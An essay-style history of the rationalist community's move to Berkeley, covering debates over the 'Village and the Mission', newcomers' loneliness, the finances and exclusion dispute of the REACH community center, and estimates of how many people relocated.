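In November 2017 bendini published *The Craft and the Community*, a very long essay that he called a post-mortem and resurrection. He thought the typical rationalist was about as successful as they would have been without discovering the community, and he blamed the community's demographics, culture and location. He wrote that, "if we are to believe" Mowshowitz, centering the community in Berkeley was quite possibly its worst strategic mistake. He granted that important work went on there and that some organizations, such as MIRI, belonged there, but he thought most individuals and most other groups did not.

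He had not visited Berkeley, joking that he might not come back with his findings, and had pieced the picture together from online discussions instead. By then Mowshowitz was relying on Constantin and bendini was relying on Mowshowitz, so their three essays describing the same decline were not independent accounts.

The most original part of the essay argues that people lost the mission simply because they were exhausted. Its example is a software engineer from Ohio who moves to Berkeley to help improve the world, takes a job at Facebook to pay for it, and drives 90 minutes each way. Of his 112 waking hours a week, bendini assigns 50 to the office, 15 to driving, 5 to work email and 24 to meals, chores and getting ready for bed or work. That leaves him 18 hours, when he is already tired, for friends, exercise, events and the blog that made him interesting.

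A reader asked who lives in Berkeley and works at Facebook, and why anyone would drive when there were trains and company buses. A bus ride can take just as long, but the engineer could write on it. The example also assumes that he found no work closer to home. Still, anyone who moved without a job at one of the nonprofits had to spend time earning enough to pay the high rent.

bendini did similar sums for families. With three-bedroom houses at around a million dollars, he calculated that a couple would need a $200,000 deposit and would then pay about $48,000 a year on the loan. Daycare would cost about $22,800 per child. If one parent stayed home to teach the children, the other would need to earn around $200,000. A parent in the comments on the essay answered that nobody had to live that way. At least three group houses had children in them, and the other residents helped to look after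 them. Her husband was also setting up a homeschooling center that they hoped would cost half as much as daycare, though they expected it to be about two years before it took its first children. This supports Constantin's claim that Berkeley was learning to take care of its own. It does not show that the place was affordable for people outside those houses.

His other main argument was about trust. He quoted Mowshowitz, who never assumed that a plan with a friend in the Bay Area would happen and reckoned that about half did. bendini explained this partly by turnover, using the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. Suppose that each player gets 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, while a player who cheats a cooperator gets 5. Cheating then gains 2 points now but, if the partner never forgives,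 loses 2 in every later round. Cooperating makes sense only if the players have at least an even chance of meeting again after each round. In a town where people keep leaving, that chance is lower, so people have less reason to keep their promises.

The model leaves out gossip. Someone who breaks a lease in a community of 300 may never live with the same housemates again, but their next housemates will probably hear about it. They may not act on it, though. Arnold, whom bendini quoted, observed that when people left a group house, even after signing a lease, everyone acted as if filling the room was the remaining tenants' job.

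bendini's remedy was to start again in Manchester, in the north of England, where living was cheap, and the first members had already moved. It went wrong in a familiar way. In a later comment under the essay, the owner of the project's house reported that residents had left without notice owing him roughly £3,000 in rent and bills, and concluded that the project was "now doomed". Somebody replied that the amounts were in dispute. One small failure can't prove much about cities, but it does suggest that a cheaper location was not enough to make people reliable.

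Several readers wanted the essay to be more specific. bendini had written that people who moved to Berkeley went quiet online and seemed different six months later, and that something was happening to them. A reader who had moved there to work for MIRI asked how he could tell whether it had happened to him. Another reader thought the people who went quiet might just be talking to others in person.

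A third reader pointed out that a proper post-mortem would examine what people had tried to build and why it failed. bendini barely discussed CFAR and left out MetaMed, a defunct medical research startup with rationalist founders. Mowshowitz, who had worked at MetaMed, replied that its business idea had been quite bad, but that most startups fail and it was crazy to conclude from one failure that rationalists couldn't run companies. He was right, and the same caution applies to Constantin's claim about outside projects.

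### The Village and the Mission

In May 2019, after more than a year in Berkeley, Arnold wrote *The Relationship Between the Village and the Mission*, which gave the two sides of the argument the names many people have used since. A friend had told him in 2015 that being a rationalist in New York was like going to a club once a week, while in Berkeley it was like living in a small village, where you met people on the way to the grocery store. Arnold thought people came to Berkeley either for that village or for the mission of making sure humanity flourishes.

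He agreed with Constantin that the Mission and the Village needed different rules. Someone running a mission project must be able to tell a colleague that they aren't good enough yet, or that their work is doing harm. A village has to look after members who are sick or depressed. But he did not think the Village could hold together without the Mission. He had watched groups of atheists try to build something like a church and drift apart because they had nothing in particular to gather around. In Berkeley, the Mission gave even people who weren't working on it a shared story. Like Mowshowitz, he wanted some barriers to entry, because a village that tried to take care of everybody would be overwhelmed.

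On the facts, though, Arnold nearly reversed Constantin's verdict. He wrote that over the previous ten years the Mission had acquired serious infrastructure, while people had put much less deliberate effort into building a home. The Village still struggled to look after its members. Both writers had lived in Berkeley, but they may have been using different standards, since Constantin compared its homes with ordinary American life and Arnold compared them with what a good village would provide. Arnold also wrote a year and a half later, after more grants and hiring.

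Arnold attributed the neglect to a single status ladder that everyone seemed to be on, running from newcomers without friends to people who advised billionaires. People who would have felt secure in an ordinary town felt like failures beside those advisers. Anyone good at organizing village life soon got an offer from a mission organization, and usually took it. He did not think this was entirely fixable, because the Mission mattered more to him, but he wanted people to be able to earn respect for village work and those on the Mission to contribute something to it.

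Arnold also granted part of Hoffman's complaint. He acknowledged that some people had come to Berkeley for rationality and found that most events felt like "glorified speed-dating". Hoffman had concluded that the project was never real, but Arnold saw unmet demand and suggested that people run more events that taught a skill.

One reader objected that tying the village to the Mission was dangerous. The reader argued that if the Mission pays your salary, any criticism of it feels like a threat to your income, and if it also provides your home and friends, you will find it even harder to think about whether the Mission is any good. Jessica Taylor's account of MIRI illustrates the worry. Arnold called this kind of concern the strongest argument for keeping the village separate from the Mission. He had already written that people needed to be able to decide the Mission was not for them without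 feeling they had wasted years.

His advice to people thinking of moving was far more cautious than the advice of 2017. He said they should "probably not" come for the sake of the Village. He thought moving made sense for people who had a mission job lined up, already knew whom they would live with, or were ready to put a lot of work into building what they wanted. Others could try visiting for a few months. He said anyone leaving another city should first try to find someone to replace them there.

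### Evidence that nobody collected

Participants had suggested three ways Berkeley could have become less focused on the mission, and records of individual people would have distinguished between them. If Hoffman was right about casual newcomers, longtime members would have kept their goals while the people around them changed. If Mowshowitz was right about the culture, the same people would have become less ambitious the longer they stayed. If Gaensbauer was right about effective altruism, people would have kept doing the same work but stopped coming to rationalist events.

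It would also have mattered whether people were considering the number of rationalists working on the mission or their share of the community. Suppose that 60 of 100 rationalists in Berkeley worked on the mission in 2012, and 100 of 300 did in 2017. The share would have fallen from 60 to 33 percent, and an older member would have been right to notice the change, but 40 more people would have been doing the work. Constantin and Mowshowitz wrote about the feel of the place, which depends mostly on the share, while the effect on existential risk depends more on how many people are working on it and how well.

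Somebody could have tested Constantin's advice about hiring by listing every outward-facing project that rationalists had started, noting how many of the staff came from the community, and comparing the results with those of similar projects elsewhere. Some projects would have been hard to classify. The relaunch of LessWrong, for example, owed something to friendship, which counts against her advice. But many of the site's users were rationalists, so she could reasonably have called it a community project that happened to be online.

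The hardest thing to establish, as with CFAR's alumni, is what the movers would have done at home. Immigration rules might have helped a little. Gaensbauer thought Vancouver had lost fewer people than American cities mainly because Canadians found it so hard to settle in the United States. Someone could have compared Canadians who wanted to move and got a visa with those who wanted to and didn't, and asked a few years later what each had worked on. That would have been better evidence than anyone in the dispute had, though the groups would have been small, and the results would have been somewhat biased in Berkeley's favor because employers tend to sponsor the strongest candidates.

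## Newcomers and the Berkeley REACH community center

Nobody tracked what became of the work of people who moved to Berkeley, but several of them described what it was like to arrive. Many had trouble making friends, a problem that predated the push to move. Rationalists in New York and Berkeley held winter solstice celebrations, and Raymond Arnold, who came from New York for Berkeley's in 2014, remembered its theme as people continually coming to the Bay Area for a community that was not really there. He recalled that everyone seemed lonely and was trying to get time with a tiny number of well-connected people. Arnold had expected a thriving community, because the Bay Area had so many rationalists and kept taking New York's most active ones. The Berkeley solstice returned to the theme in 2015, so people who urged their friends to move in 2017 had good reason to know about the problem.

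On 28 April 2017, a few months before his own move, Arnold ran an "unconference" in the office that MIRI and CFAR shared. At an unconference, the participants choose the topics. He called the project Hufflepuff, after the *Harry Potter* school house known for loyalty and hard work. He told the 40 or so participants that friendship was a skill, and that if 300 people were not getting the connection they wanted, someone was probably making a systematic mistake.

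One discussion group thought hosts were probably making a mistake when they stopped inviting slightly awkward or annoying guests without telling them why. Hosts often feel too uncomfortable to mention the problem, but many of these guests would gladly change if told, and people who are still learning social skills live in fear of exclusion. The group suggested that hosts state the rules of their events and kindly remind people of them, though Arnold worried that hosts would apply the rules unfairly to guests they didn't know well.

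The unconference also led to a Welcoming Committee. Sarah Spikes, a software developer who joined it, reported that the committee increased the number of large open events from one a year to one every few months. She became the person newcomers wrote to, but she had little to offer them. Most of the interesting conversations took place at private events, and she couldn't invite strangers to other people's homes. She suggested meeting in person so that she could get to know them and vouch for them, but they rarely agreed, and she usually never heard from them again.

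### Full calendars

*Something about Status Ladders in Berkeley*, published in January 2018, is an anonymous visitor's account of about two months around the MIRI and CFAR office in early 2017. The visitor called the stay largely positive but also scary, and described a clear pecking order in which some people who claimed to be above such things took part. Three or four times, the visitor told somebody that a person or practice felt wrong, and the listener asked "Why do you think that?" in a way that suggested the visitor was mistaken and needed a diagnosis. This was most noticeable when the complaint was about someone of high status. Asked for details, the visitor wrote that one person had seemed sexually threatening, but that this impression might be pure noise.

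The post is weak evidence about anyone's conduct, because the visitor left out names and incidents and admitted to falsifying a quarter of the personal details. It is better evidence that an outsider found it hard to raise a concern. CFAR had no community manager during the visitor's stay, but it had appointed Elizabeth Garrett by the time the post appeared, and a commenter offered to put the visitor in touch with her in confidence.

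Another commenter had not felt welcome in Berkeley either, and wondered whether the cause was their own insecurity, unexamined tribal instincts or a half-conscious policy of keeping numbers down. A Berkeley rationalist replied that events and friendships were full, and that newcomers could be left out without anyone deciding to exclude them. People with room for a limited number of friends will invite the tenth person who comes to mind before the hundredth, and a newcomer can get in only as someone else drifts away. The same rationalist expected the community to split into two or three groups as it grew, and suspected that people felt further from the in-crowd the further they lived from Katja Grace's house on Ward Street.

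Spikes, who posted on LessWrong as stardust, agreed that many people already had as many friends as they could keep up with. But she could recall only one event with a set topic, a summer solstice, that had attracted more people than it could hold. House parties were selective, but she considered those time with friends. If she was right, newcomers could usually get into public events, but nobody had time for them afterwards.

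Spikes blamed part of this on a preference for talking one to one. In a group of eight, each person needs seven one-to-one conversations to meet everyone else, but only one if the whole group talks together. She preferred groups of five to ten and admitted she was trying to impose this preference on everyone else.

Newcomers could quickly fill the room residents have for new friends. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 300 residents has room for 15 close friends and that a tenth of these places open up each year, or 450 in all. Fifty newcomers who each wanted 15 close friends would need 750 places, so there would be too few even if residents gave every open place to a newcomer. The newcomers would have to find many of their friends among themselves, and for that they would need somewhere to meet.

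Spikes had lived in Berkeley group houses since 2015 and still counted herself among the many members who felt lonely, depressed or anxious.

Arnold (2018), in *Thoughts on the REACH Patreon*, wrote that Berkeley had not felt like home for the first several months after he moved, even though he already knew people there and had admired the place as a visitor. The New York group had about 30 members and one weekly meeting, which anyone could attend. Berkeley had a few hundred people and plenty going on, but much of it took place in private groups that were hard to find. A newcomer might arrive for a big annual event, get excited, and a few weeks later have no idea where to go next.

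He thought public meetings kept failing in Berkeley because a newcomer with few friends would start a meetup, make friends through it, and then leave it to spend time with them or to join a more prestigious project. In New York, energetic members had nowhere else to put their effort. Welcoming strangers also earned little respect, and the strangers did not always help take out the trash.

One reader of Arnold's Hufflepuff writings described an alternative, a somewhat exaggerated version of Dutch student societies. Applicants go through a frightening selection day, but those who pass get eight weeks of social events, help finding a house and a role on a committee. Berkeley had no such test, so a newcomer might never find out whether he had been accepted. The reply was that rationalists tend to dislike this kind of formality, and that a quarrel would do more damage to a group people had invested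 so much in.

Some newcomers risked not only loneliness but also being drawn into dysfunctional groups on the edges of the community. For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Brennan interviewed ten people with ties to such groups. Most members were in a precarious position, for example because they were mentally ill, unemployed or barely able to pay for somewhere to sleep in the Bay Area. One interviewee thought the early rationalists had helped people like this to become independent but later "pulled the ladder up behind them", which left struggling newcomers easy to exploit for anyone who offered help.

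Brennan was unsure about this, because the early community also had failures and the present one supports many people. But the article includes an example of the earlier kind of help. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he entered the community. As a member of Benton House, the first rationalist group house, he studied programming and his mood improved. He believed in the cause as fervently as people in the harmful groups did. Brennan thought the difference was that the people around him used his enthusiasm to help him learn practical skills and get on his feet.

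### A floor near Ashby station

Around December 2017 Spikes began thinking about opening a community center. CFAR's office had informally served as one, but CFAR now required badges to enter. When Spikes held a weekly effective altruism meeting there in February, guests had to get past a gate that was sometimes locked, a locked door and a locked elevator. She wanted a place where people could hold events, work during the day, bring their children, drop in without a plan and stay for a few nights. She first thought of buying a disused church but decided to test the idea in a rented space.

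The Berkeley Rationality and Effective Altruism Community Hub, or REACH, opened in March 2018 on the ground floor of Event Horizon, a rationalist group house. The space was about two blocks from Ashby station and within walking distance of many community members' homes. MIRI and CFAR had once had their office there, and a café that later took it over had hosted regular rationalist meetups.

Spikes paid the $4,500 monthly rent for March and April herself and spent about $1,000 on supplies, for a total of roughly $10,000. She had previously worked at Google, where she saved without budgeting because she earned more than she needed. She suspected that her habit of not thinking about money had helped, since she rented the space "somewhat impulsively". She later recalled that most of the community's high-status members had told her the project was doomed. In her June 2018 report, however, she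 wrote that most of the people she consulted wanted such a place to exist but warned her that it would be a lot of work.

In that report she wrote that 3 to 10 people usually worked there during the day, regular events drew 10 to 40, and large ones about 100. The center held three to six events a week, including effective altruism meetings, meditation, game days, musical theater karaoke and discussions of biological risks. A series of programming help sessions ended because too few people came. Spikes had the least success with children, because the rooms were not soundproof and a noisy game would disrupt any discussion next door.

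In its September update, Berkeley REACH (2018) counted 909 visits by about 300 people between 26 April and 30 August, using a sign-in sheet by the door. Spikes guessed that at most 80 percent of visitors signed in, which implies at least 1,136 visits, or about nine a day. Many of the 300 were travelers rather than members of the Berkeley community, which also had about 300 people. Those who signed in did so three times on average over the four months, which suggests a few regulars and many people who came once or twice.

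In a July survey with around 40 responses, people were unsure when they could drop in to the center, whether they had to be quiet there and what the social rules were. REACH responded by setting aside days for quiet work, with breaks for conversation, and naming "stewards" who could open the space and help others host events.

### Who owed what to newcomers

Ben Hoffman, who had by then left the Bay Area, made the moral case for REACH in April 2018. He wrote that members of a community need somewhere to be together, as religions have churches, universities have campuses and towns have libraries. In a cheap city members can often use each other's spare rooms, but hardly anyone in the Bay Area had one. He concluded that anyone who had supported recruiting people into the community had a duty to give corresponding support to looking after them once they came, and that people who could not afford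 to do this could not afford to support recruitment either.

This demand is reasonable for an organization that pays for recruitment and benefits from it, since every arrival makes it harder for the next one to find friends. It is harder to apply to the push to Berkeley because no single body ran it. A person who mentions a vacancy at MIRI to a friend in Ohio has not obviously promised that friend a social life. The duty seems strongest for those who advertised the social life itself, as Scott Alexander did with the houses on Ward Street, though he had warned that some people found the community disappointing. Alexander did help REACH by publicizing its fundraiser on Patreon, a website where supporters pledge money every month, and so did Hoffman and Arnold. Pledges reached $2,500 a month in a little over two weeks.

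Institutions were more hesitant. The Centre for Effective Altruism, where Spikes had worked until February, turned down her first application because her group had no track record and she had not defined clearly enough what would count as success. BERI also refused at first, at least partly because REACH was not yet legally a charity.

Hoffman objected to asking founders for a story about impact in advance. He argued that a founder with an uncertain project would have to either pitch a plan she didn't expect to follow or stick to a bad plan to keep her word. Useful work that is hard to measure would get no money and would fall to unpaid volunteers, who were more often women. He also thought that covering the rent was not enough, and that Spikes deserved some return for her time and for risking her savings.

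Arnold accepted much of this but thought the Centre for Effective Altruism had probably been right to refuse, because nobody could yet tell how REACH would turn out. He suggested that large funders treat the monthly pledges as evidence, since they came from people who used the center, and consider matching them. He did not think REACH should be any funder's top priority. His best example of a meetup that had made a difference to the world was a Boston group that supplied enthusiasm and volunteers for the founding of the Future of Life Institute. The example is a good argument for funding community spaces, but not for putting them, or the people who use them, in Berkeley.

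A visitor who cared mainly about effective altruism's goals doubted that institutions should fund the center at all. The visitor argued that a community of hundreds could afford a center if it wanted one, and that grantmakers had no reason to overrule it if it didn't. The visitor had found CFAR's office a better place to work, with a trivial wait of about a minute at the door, and suggested that a web page listing spare couches, with small payments to the houses that offered them, might replace the guest rooms. Arnold answered that CFAR did not seem to want its office to be a community center, and that hosts who promise their living rooms to the public often come to regret it.

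One weakness in the point about affording it is that everyone could use REACH whether or not they paid, so each member had a reason to leave the cost to others. Those who gained most were often new arrivals without jobs, who could least afford to pledge. A shortfall would therefore have been poor evidence that people did not value the place. The same visitor also worried that REACH, one of the community's most public places, made a bad impression because it was visibly short of money and had donated clothes lying around. The visitor was happier after a later visit, and thought the back rooms now looked more like a place to work than a thrift store.

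### Did the money cover the rent?

In June 2018 the landlord raised the rent from $4,500 to $6,000 a month and wanted a decision on a year-long lease by 1 July. A public appeal that month brought in about $18,000 in one-time donations, which paid an $11,000 deposit and left about $7,000 for administration and savings. REACH then signed a lease from 1 August 2018 to 31 August 2019.

Between late June and September, monthly pledges varied between $4,400 and $5,600, and rented rooms brought in about $1,500 more. This gave REACH a total income of between $5,900 and $7,100 a month, and it paid for some improvements as well as the rent. By the September update, pledges had fallen to $4,478. The table is based on the assumptions that they stayed there and that the new lease kept the rent at $6,000.

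| | Per month | Over the 13-month lease |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | $6,000 | $78,000 |
| Monthly pledges | $4,478 | $58,214 |
| Rented rooms | about $1,500 | about $19,500 |
| Shortfall before grants | about $22 | about $290 |
| Grants for operations and rent | about $2,920 | $38,000 |

Income from pledges and rooms almost exactly covered the center's rent, leaving nothing for a manager, supplies or repairs. Spikes estimated that running the center took 10 to 30 hours a week, and she had taken outside work to pay her own bills.

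BERI gave $24,000 for operations that October, and the Centre for Effective Altruism gave $14,000 toward the rent in December. The table omits a further $5,000 that the EA Meta Fund gave in November, because it was for settling disputes. Both of the larger funders had turned Spikes down in the spring, and by the time their money arrived she had attendance figures and an incorporated nonprofit to show them. But she had to commit to the lease months before she knew about the grants, and small donors funded REACH in the meantime. In her account, each funder asked different questions and it was unclear which to approach when.

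Spikes had said in June that the center needed about $6,600 a month in pledges to be sustainable. Pledges of $4,478 a month would fall about $27,600 short over the lease, which the $38,000 in grants more than covered. Even so, the manager's pay was modest. BERI's grant would have come to about $23 an hour if all of it had gone to someone working 20 hours a week for a year.

From May to August, REACH's rent probably came to about $22,500, or about $20 for each of the estimated visits. Arnold reckoned that a good meeting was worth at least $10 to a person who would happily pay $15 for a movie. If 15 people who could afford it each paid $10 at a weekly meeting, they would contribute $600 a month. REACH would have needed ten such meetings a week to pay the rent, but it had three to six events a week. By Arnold's minimum, events alone did not justify the cost, so the case for REACH depended on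 the people who worked or slept there and on benefits worth more than a movie ticket.

One donor asked for results showing that REACH was valuable to the wider world and not only pleasant for its members. Another supporter proposed tests, such as ten people changing where they donated or what they worked on, or five people joining the community through REACH, with at least one of them doing useful work. Spikes declined to put probabilities on these. She did not know of anyone who had changed where they donated, but she thought at least five people had become much more involved than they otherwise would have, and some of them were applying for jobs in fields that effective altruists considered important. At least one person had found a short-term contract through REACH. Nobody could check what these people would have done without the center.

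### The REACH Panel

REACH's hardest problem soon became deciding whom to turn away and on what grounds, since a public center can't leave people out without explanation as the host of a private party can. Berkeley REACH's *REACH Panel Nomination Form* (2018) invited nominations until 7 September for a panel to help resolve disputes in and around the center. Anyone who had given $50, volunteered for five hours or run three events could vote for its members later that month.

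A commenter objected that ten members were about three times too many to reach a sensible decision. Someone who had attended a planning meeting explained that only three or four would handle each case, and that each side would probably choose one of them. The organizers wanted ten because they expected the work to burn people out.

They already had a case waiting. In June Spikes had asked a close friend of Hoffman's not to come to REACH for the time being. In *Why I am no longer supporting REACH*, Hoffman complained that neither he nor his friend knew the details of the accusation. He had asked in September whether an investigation was under way, and a month later had received no answer. He thought people could exclude whomever they liked from their own homes, but that a community center must explain an exclusion to its members, who otherwise could not know the rules or protect themselves.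 He stopped donating, though he still thought communities should spend money on such places.

Spikes replied that the main accusation was already public on Twitter. She had received further reports in confidence, and would not share the details without the consent of the people who made them. She had no experience running an investigation, so she had started setting up a panel. This took longer than she hoped because some people felt she had not advertised the first call for nominations widely enough. Once the panel existed, it had to deal with a more urgent case. She had asked the friend to stay away until there was a fair procedure, and did not regard this as a ban. A commenter found the distinction evasive, since the friend had been absent for months and nobody had started to investigate.

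Both had a point. Without confidentiality, people may not report someone with influential friends, and the anonymous visitor of 2017 had found it hard to complain even informally. But a person who doesn't know the accusation can't answer it, and a temporary exclusion with no end date works much like a permanent one. A larger institution would already have had trained staff and a procedure, but REACH had one part-time director, who was going through several personal crises that autumn.

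### A reason to move, or help for those who had

REACH opened too late to have drawn anyone to Berkeley in 2016 or 2017. Spikes's reasons for starting it were nearly all about people who had already arrived, such as newcomers whose messages she could not usefully answer. Like a group house, it gave strangers a way to join the community, but it required less commitment.

REACH may have made some later moves easier. Its two guest rooms were full about a quarter of the time in March and at least three quarters of the time in May. The May figure is about 46 room-nights, enough for six or seven people to stay a week each. Spikes intended the rooms for visitors who wanted to get to know people while they looked for somewhere to live. One person who answered the July survey had worried before arriving about finding friends outside work, and wrote that REACH had solved this. Another, who was moving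 to the Bay Area, was glad to know there was a "default couch". Both seem to have decided to move for other reasons.

One commenter on Spikes's June report had moved to Berkeley a week earlier, had already been to several events, and felt that people there were supportive during a period of serious mental health problems. The commenter remembered hearing that the old public meetups mostly introduced new people and travelers to each other, and saw some of this at REACH, though a few established members did come. The visitor who preferred CFAR's office feared that REACH could do harm, because newcomers might settle for the easy place and never get into the private circles where they would gain more.

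Before REACH opened, Spikes could offer newcomers little more than a meeting with her, which they rarely accepted. The center was probably more useful to them because they could meet other newcomers there, who at least had time for new friends. Established members could also use the center to assess people. Spikes used events there to decide whom she trusted enough to invite to private ones. Another visitor, feeling very lonely one day, went to REACH, joined a conversation and took some of the people there out to dinner.

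### After the lease

No announcement of REACH's closing has been found, so the date and reason are unknown. The latest sign of activity is an advertisement for a free weekend workshop on effective altruism, which REACH offered to up to ten people on 18 and 19 May 2019, with meals and, for some, a place to sleep. Spikes hoped to run more of these workshops. She said that most Bay Area residents had little time for casual meetups, and that few existing meetups covered the basics.

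The lease ran out that August. Lack of money is an obvious possible reason for closing, because the 2018 grants covered only about a year, but the figures do not suggest that REACH was about to fail before then. The person running it may have grown tired of the work, or the landlord may have asked for more rent. If REACH was still open in March 2020, the pandemic would have emptied it.

The people behind the LessWrong website later opened larger spaces in Berkeley. In August 2021 they opened an office for people working on existential risk and related projects, which they closed after about a year and a half. Members had keycards and could bring guests. Their next project was Lighthaven, a renovated campus of seven buildings. Lightcone Infrastructure's *the lighthaven campus is open for bookings* lists prices of about $100 to $250 per person per day for conferences and retreats, and $25 to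 $75 per person for parties, with large discounts for projects it considers good for the world. At REACH, Spikes had suggested that people who could afford it give $5 or $10 for an evening, and everyone else could come free.

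## How many people moved and who they were

REACH had a sign-in sheet, but nobody recorded who moved to Berkeley, where they came from or why. Any estimate of how many people moved has to rely on counts of houses, surveys run for other purposes and the recollections of those who stayed behind.

### Counting houses

The most careful estimate of the community's size comes from mingyuan's *Location Discussion Takeaways*. Mingyuan counted about 30 rationalist group houses in Berkeley and 8 in San Francisco, and assumed that they held an average of five people each and that half the community lived in them. That makes 380 people, but mingyuan put the number before the pandemic at 400 or more because the method probably missed some. Nearly 300 people had bought tickets for the 2019 winter solstice, and open meetups and parties drew about 150, not always the same people.

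The estimate depends heavily on the guess that half lived in group houses. If two thirds did, the total falls to 285, and if one third did, it rises to 570. Scott Alexander's 2017 figure of a "few hundred" is consistent with all three totals.

Not all of these Bay Area residents had moved there to join the rationalists. Some had come to study at Berkeley or write software and met the community afterwards. One of the region's advantages, mingyuan thought, was that talented people kept arriving for the university and the technology jobs whether or not anyone urged them to.

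CFAR is the only organization known to have asked people whether they had moved because of it. By June 2017, about 66 of its alumni had said yes. Some of them had moved well before 2016, and the figure leaves out everyone who came because of a blog, a friend or a job offer.

By a rough calculation, the number of people who moved for the community from 2016 to 2018 was probably somewhere between several dozen and 200 or so. Raymond Arnold spoke of a community of about 300 people in the spring of 2017. If a tenth of them left in a typical year, 30 newcomers a year had to join to keep the number steady, or 90 over the three years. If the community was also growing toward 400 by early 2020, it needed about 36 more a year, for a three-year total of about 200. If a fifth left each year, the range becomes 180 to 290. Some of these newcomers already lived nearby, so the number who moved was smaller.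 Nobody measured the rate at which people left, and a better figure for it would change the estimate more than a better count of houses would.

### What the surveys can show

Few people answered the rationalists' own survey while the push was under way. *2023 Survey Results* (Screwtape, 2024) reports that a record 3,083 people answered the LessWrong survey in 2016, but only about 300 did in 2017 and 61 in 2020. It lists no survey for 2018 or 2019. Even if every respondent had named a city, comparing such different samples would show little about how many people moved.

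Alexander also surveyed the readers of Slate Star Codex. A commenter on *The Berkeley Community & The Rest Of Us* looked at the results in 2018 and saw many middle-sized groups rather than one or two places far ahead of the rest. No published table of the results by city has been found.

Effective altruists continued to survey their community, and their surveys are the best available, though many effective altruists are not rationalists. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* covers 2,607 people who called themselves effective altruists. Of these, 234 (9 percent) lived in the Bay Area, 178 in London and 96 in New York. In 2019, 162 respondents lived in the Bay Area. They made up 6.5 percent of all respondents, or 8.8 percent if one excludes the quarter who skipped the question about cities. The share was 6.3 percent in the *EA Survey 2020*.

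The Bay Area's share fell in the years right after the push, but it could have fallen even if the number of people there was growing, because effective altruism was spreading to new countries. The proportion of respondents outside the five main ones (the United States, Britain, Germany, Australia and Canada) grew from 22 percent in 2018 to 31 percent in 2020.

The counts also vary erratically from year to year. The Bay Area had a clear lead over London in 2015, hardly any in 2017, and a 31 percent lead in 2018. No obvious event in either place explains this, so the more likely explanation is that different people filled in the form each year.

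The bigger problem is that Rethink Priorities asked only where people currently lived, so its data can't distinguish a respondent who moved from Melbourne in 2016 from one who grew up in Oakland. The people who had joined the movement earliest lived overwhelmingly in the United States and Britain, and Rethink Priorities acknowledged that some of them might have joined elsewhere and moved later. Asking where each person lived when they first heard of effective altruism would have helped considerably to separate those who moved from those who were already there.

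The most committed people may have gathered in the Bay Area. In 2019, 62 of the 414 respondents (15 percent) who rated their own involvement as highest lived there, about twice the share among respondents in general. But the description of the top rating gave working for an effective altruist organization as an example, which is much easier to do in a city that has such organizations.

In the comments on *The Berkeley Community & The Rest Of Us*, two people disagreed about whether the Bay Area was unusually dominant. One thought the sizes of a healthy movement's hubs should roughly follow a power law, with a few large hubs, more medium ones and many small ones, but saw one or two giants and then groups a hundred times smaller that were struggling to survive. The other replied that a giant followed by many small groups is close to a power law, and that the effective altruists' hubs were, if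 anything, rather even in size.

The 2018 counts support the reply. Under Zipf's law, a power law that fits city populations in many countries, the *n*th largest place has 1/*n* as many people as the largest. The Bay Area had 234 respondents, so the seventh largest place should have had about 33 and the tenth about 23. Oxford came seventh with 56, and Cambridge in England came tenth with 35.

The first commenter accepted the numbers but disputed the conclusion, because a survey counts someone who barely takes part the same as someone who runs an organization. A city could lose the three people who did all the organizing, and its figure in the table would hardly change.

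### Accounts from the cities they left

People in other cities said much the same had happened to them. Evan Gaensbauer collected their stories in *The Berkeley Community & The Rest Of Us* in May 2018, along with Zvi Mowshowitz's 2017 complaint about New York. The last column of the table below shows how many effective altruists in each city answered the 2018 survey.

| City | Reported departures for the Bay Area | When | Respondents in 2018 |
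|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Most of the leading members, then two more | Some years before 2017, then in 2017 | 96 |
| Melbourne | A whole generation of rationalists | A few years before 2018 | 59 |
| Seattle | At least six people, including organizers | Within two years, once AI safety had money | 38 |
| Vancouver | Few | | 26 |

If six people left a group about the size of Seattle's, the group lost about a seventh of its members. The comparison is rough, because the survey covers effective altruists and came after the departures, but it shows why the departure of a few people, too few to be noticed in Berkeley, could upset the community in another city.

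Melbourne's case is the most dramatic, though it falls partly outside the period. Gaensbauer had met several former members of the Melbourne group in Berkeley "a few years ago", so at least some of them must have left before the push peaked. They had mixed feelings. They thought it obvious that they should go where they could do the most about existential risk, but one was uneasy that a group second only to the Bay Area's had lost so many people at once. Melbourne still had plenty of effective altruists in 2018, whether remaining or new, since it tied with Berlin for fifth place in that year's survey, just ahead of Oxford.

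Local members did not always agree with Gaensbauer's post. Gaensbauer wrote that Seattle's Rationality Reading Group, which had read all of the Sequences, had stopped meeting regularly for more than a year. Its founder replied that they had started the group in 2015, left Seattle in late 2016 and handed it over to capable people, and that as far as they knew it had met every week since. The founder also said that the city's ordinary LessWrong meetup had become an effective altruism meetup before the reading group existed, and that the local rationalist community had since grown and filled several group houses. The founder agreed that people had left for Berkeley. Gaensbauer edited the post but left in the claim that the group had stopped meeting regularly for more than a year.

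Even first-hand numbers were unreliable. Gaensbauer recalled in one comment that Vancouver went from two rationalist houses to four in six months, and in another that it went from one to three in eight months. The gain was two houses in both accounts.

Mowshowitz's account of New York is the angriest. He wrote that Berkeley had taken most of the "high-level rationalists" who started in New York, that the New York group had collapsed for years as a result, and that it had almost lost its only meeting space because two more vital members left. He was still getting invitations to move in May 2018, the latest of them the day before he wrote. He also described someone whom an effective altruist organization had recruited away from New York and who then recruited others.

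But Berkeley was not responsible for every loss. Mowshowitz blamed the failure of MetaMed, a medical research startup, for the departure of several key members, including Sarah Constantin. Another New Yorker returned from a CFAR event in March 2018 and began improving the weekly meetup, which gained new members, a second venue in a penthouse and a visit from a famous writer. This person pointed out that their wife and several of their best friends had moved to New York from the Bay Area, and asked whether people in the Bay Area should complain too. The commenter who had checked the survey data disliked the word "raiding" because the people who moved had chosen to do so.

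All these accounts come from people who cared enough about their local group to write about it. Someone whose group lost nobody had no reason to join the thread, so four cities and a handful of comments are not enough to support Gaensbauer's conclusion that many local stories might be "a single global one." The accounts do agree that the people who left were disproportionately those who had been running the groups.

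### Who moved

Organizers are the easiest movers to identify, because other people noticed when they left. Arnold, who had led events in New York, moved in August 2017. By 2020 mingyuan had followed the four friends who left Chicago in 2015. Both then spent much of their time in Berkeley writing about the community or trying to improve it.

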